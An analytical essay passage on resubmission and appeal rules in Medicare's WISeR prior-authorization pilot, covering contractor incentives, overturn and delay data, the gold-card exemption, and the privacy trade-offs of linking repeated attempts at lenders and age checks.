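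CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) requires contractors to accept unlimited resubmissions and normally to answer within three days. In a refusal letter, the contractor must explain the decision in detail and tell the doctor that they can resubmit. A contractor may dismiss a duplicate request that arrives while the first is still under review, but the doctor can send the same request again afterwards. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, a human clinician must review every refusal, and a doctor who resubmits can ask to discuss the case with a clinician.

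Contractors, rather than doctors, pay for the extra reviews. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* presents this as a reason for contractors to get the first decision right. They receive a share of the money their refusals save, but only once per patient and service, and nothing if a resubmission or appeal reverses the refusal.

This incentive seems weak compared with the reward for refusing. The contractor's basic rate is 25% of what Medicare typically spends on the service, before adjustments, so a refusal that stands could earn $2,500 on a $10,000 procedure. If handling a resubmission costs the contractor $100 (an invented figure), the contractor profits from refusing unless more than 96% of such refusals are reversed. Audits and the threat of losing the contract also encourage care, but records obtained by the digital-rights group EFF show that poor quality scores reduce payments by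 only 5% to 10%.

The American Hospital Association objects in *AHA Comments on CMS WISeR Model* (2025) that resubmission is no substitute for an appeal. Under WISeR, no one can appeal a refusal until the doctor has provided the treatment, submitted a claim and had Medicare deny it. Until then, the doctor can only resubmit to the contractor, which loses money if it reverses a refusal. The association wants patients to be able to appeal before treatment, as they can in Medicare Advantage, the version of Medicare run by private insurers. It also wants contractors to be paid flat fees. The objection is strong because the same interested party decides every resubmission.

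Unlimited resubmission also gives unnecessary procedures repeated chances of approval. Doctors' time limits this, but some suppliers have a lot of money at stake.

There is little data on how often resubmission succeeds. The Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026) cites a report that about 62% of requests in Texas received initial approval, and 84% after a physician's review. If every reversal followed a resubmission, 58% of the initial refusals would have been overturned. But a clinician has to review each refusal before the contractor issues it, so some of the increase may come from requests that the software didn't approve but a doctor then did. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* gives the same figures and doesn't show how many of the reversals followed a resubmission. In a June letter (Office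 of Rep. DelBene, 2026), members of Congress asked CMS for the overturn rate and the share of refused requests that Medicare eventually paid.

There is better evidence that the process was slow. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* (Hanson, 2026) reports that CMS warned four of the six contractors in the first three months. New Jersey's contractor had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, and Washington's had sent out blank or incomplete letters, which leave a doctor guessing what to correct. In a survey of 16 Washington hospitals, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that used to take about two weeks. The letter to CMS says that some doctors waited on the phone for up to 90 minutes to discuss a refusal. A right to resubmit is less useful to a patient in pain if each attempt takes weeks.

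Even with unlimited resubmission, the reviews seem to have reduced treatment. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarises an October study in the medical journal JAMA. In the pilot's first six months, the use of epidural steroid injections fell by about 15% relative to other states, and the use of other targeted services fell by about 20%. The figures don't show how much of the forgone treatment was unnecessary, or how many doctors stopped requesting approval.

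WISeR also lets doctors skip the reviews for a year or more if they submit at least 10 requests and win approval for at least 90%. The contractor may then check up to 10 of their records a year. Contractors can accept a lower approval rate, and Washington's contractor uses 80%, according to Virtix Health's *July WISeR Updates* (2026). The exemption saves reliable doctors a lot of work, but it conflicts with the advice to audit everyone equally, since a dishonest supplier gains most by first earning an exemption.

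### Linking attempts to one person

Limits, rising thresholds and records of failed audits all depend on knowing which attempts belong together. This is unusually easy in WISeR because each request carries the patient's name, date of birth and Medicare number, and the doctor's registration number. CMS counts a request as a resubmission if the same doctor asks for the same service for the same patient within 120 days of the first decision. If the patient goes to a second doctor, that doctor's request counts as new. This matters little while resubmissions are unlimited, but under a limit it would give more attempts to patients with access to several doctors.

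A lender without a reliable identity number could link people by name and date of birth, but it would make mistakes. Among 1,000 applicants with the same common name and birthdays spread over 60 years, about 45 would share their date of birth with another applicant in the group. For some of them, a stranger would already have used up their attempts. The problem would be worst in communities where many people share a few surnames. The lender might also mistake someone who changed her name after marrying for a new applicant.

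Better linking requires more personal data. The lender has to keep records of people it has refused, who never became its customers. It can replace each identity number with a code, but a thief who knows how the lender generates the codes may be able to reverse them. American Social Security numbers have only nine digits, so the thief could calculate the code for each of the billion possible numbers and look for matches. Using a secret key to generate the codes prevents this unless the thief steals the key too. Deleting the records after a fixed period would limit the damage from a theft.

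Linking a person's attempts at an age check may defeat the purpose of face scans, which many people choose because they don't want to show an identity document. To count their attempts without an account, a website would have to track their devices or store a description of their faces. A register shared across websites or lenders would make limits harder to evade, but one refusal could then count against a person at all of them.

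People can still get around a limit by using extra accounts or other people. Someone with a 5% chance of passing each attempt and a limit of two attempts has about a 10% chance of passing at least once. With five accounts, the chance rises to about 40%. A lender can largely prevent this by checking identity before it pays out the loan, because an acceptance under an invented name is then worthless. The applicant could ask a relative to borrow the money and pass it on, but the relative would be responsible for the debt.

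Checking identity at that stage is much less effective against test queries. Someone mapping the boundary doesn't need to collect a loan on his test queries, so he can submit them under many names and use what he learns in a single application under his own. To stop him, the lender would have to verify identity before giving any answer. Enforcing Stewart's limit of 50 queries per person would require the same check.
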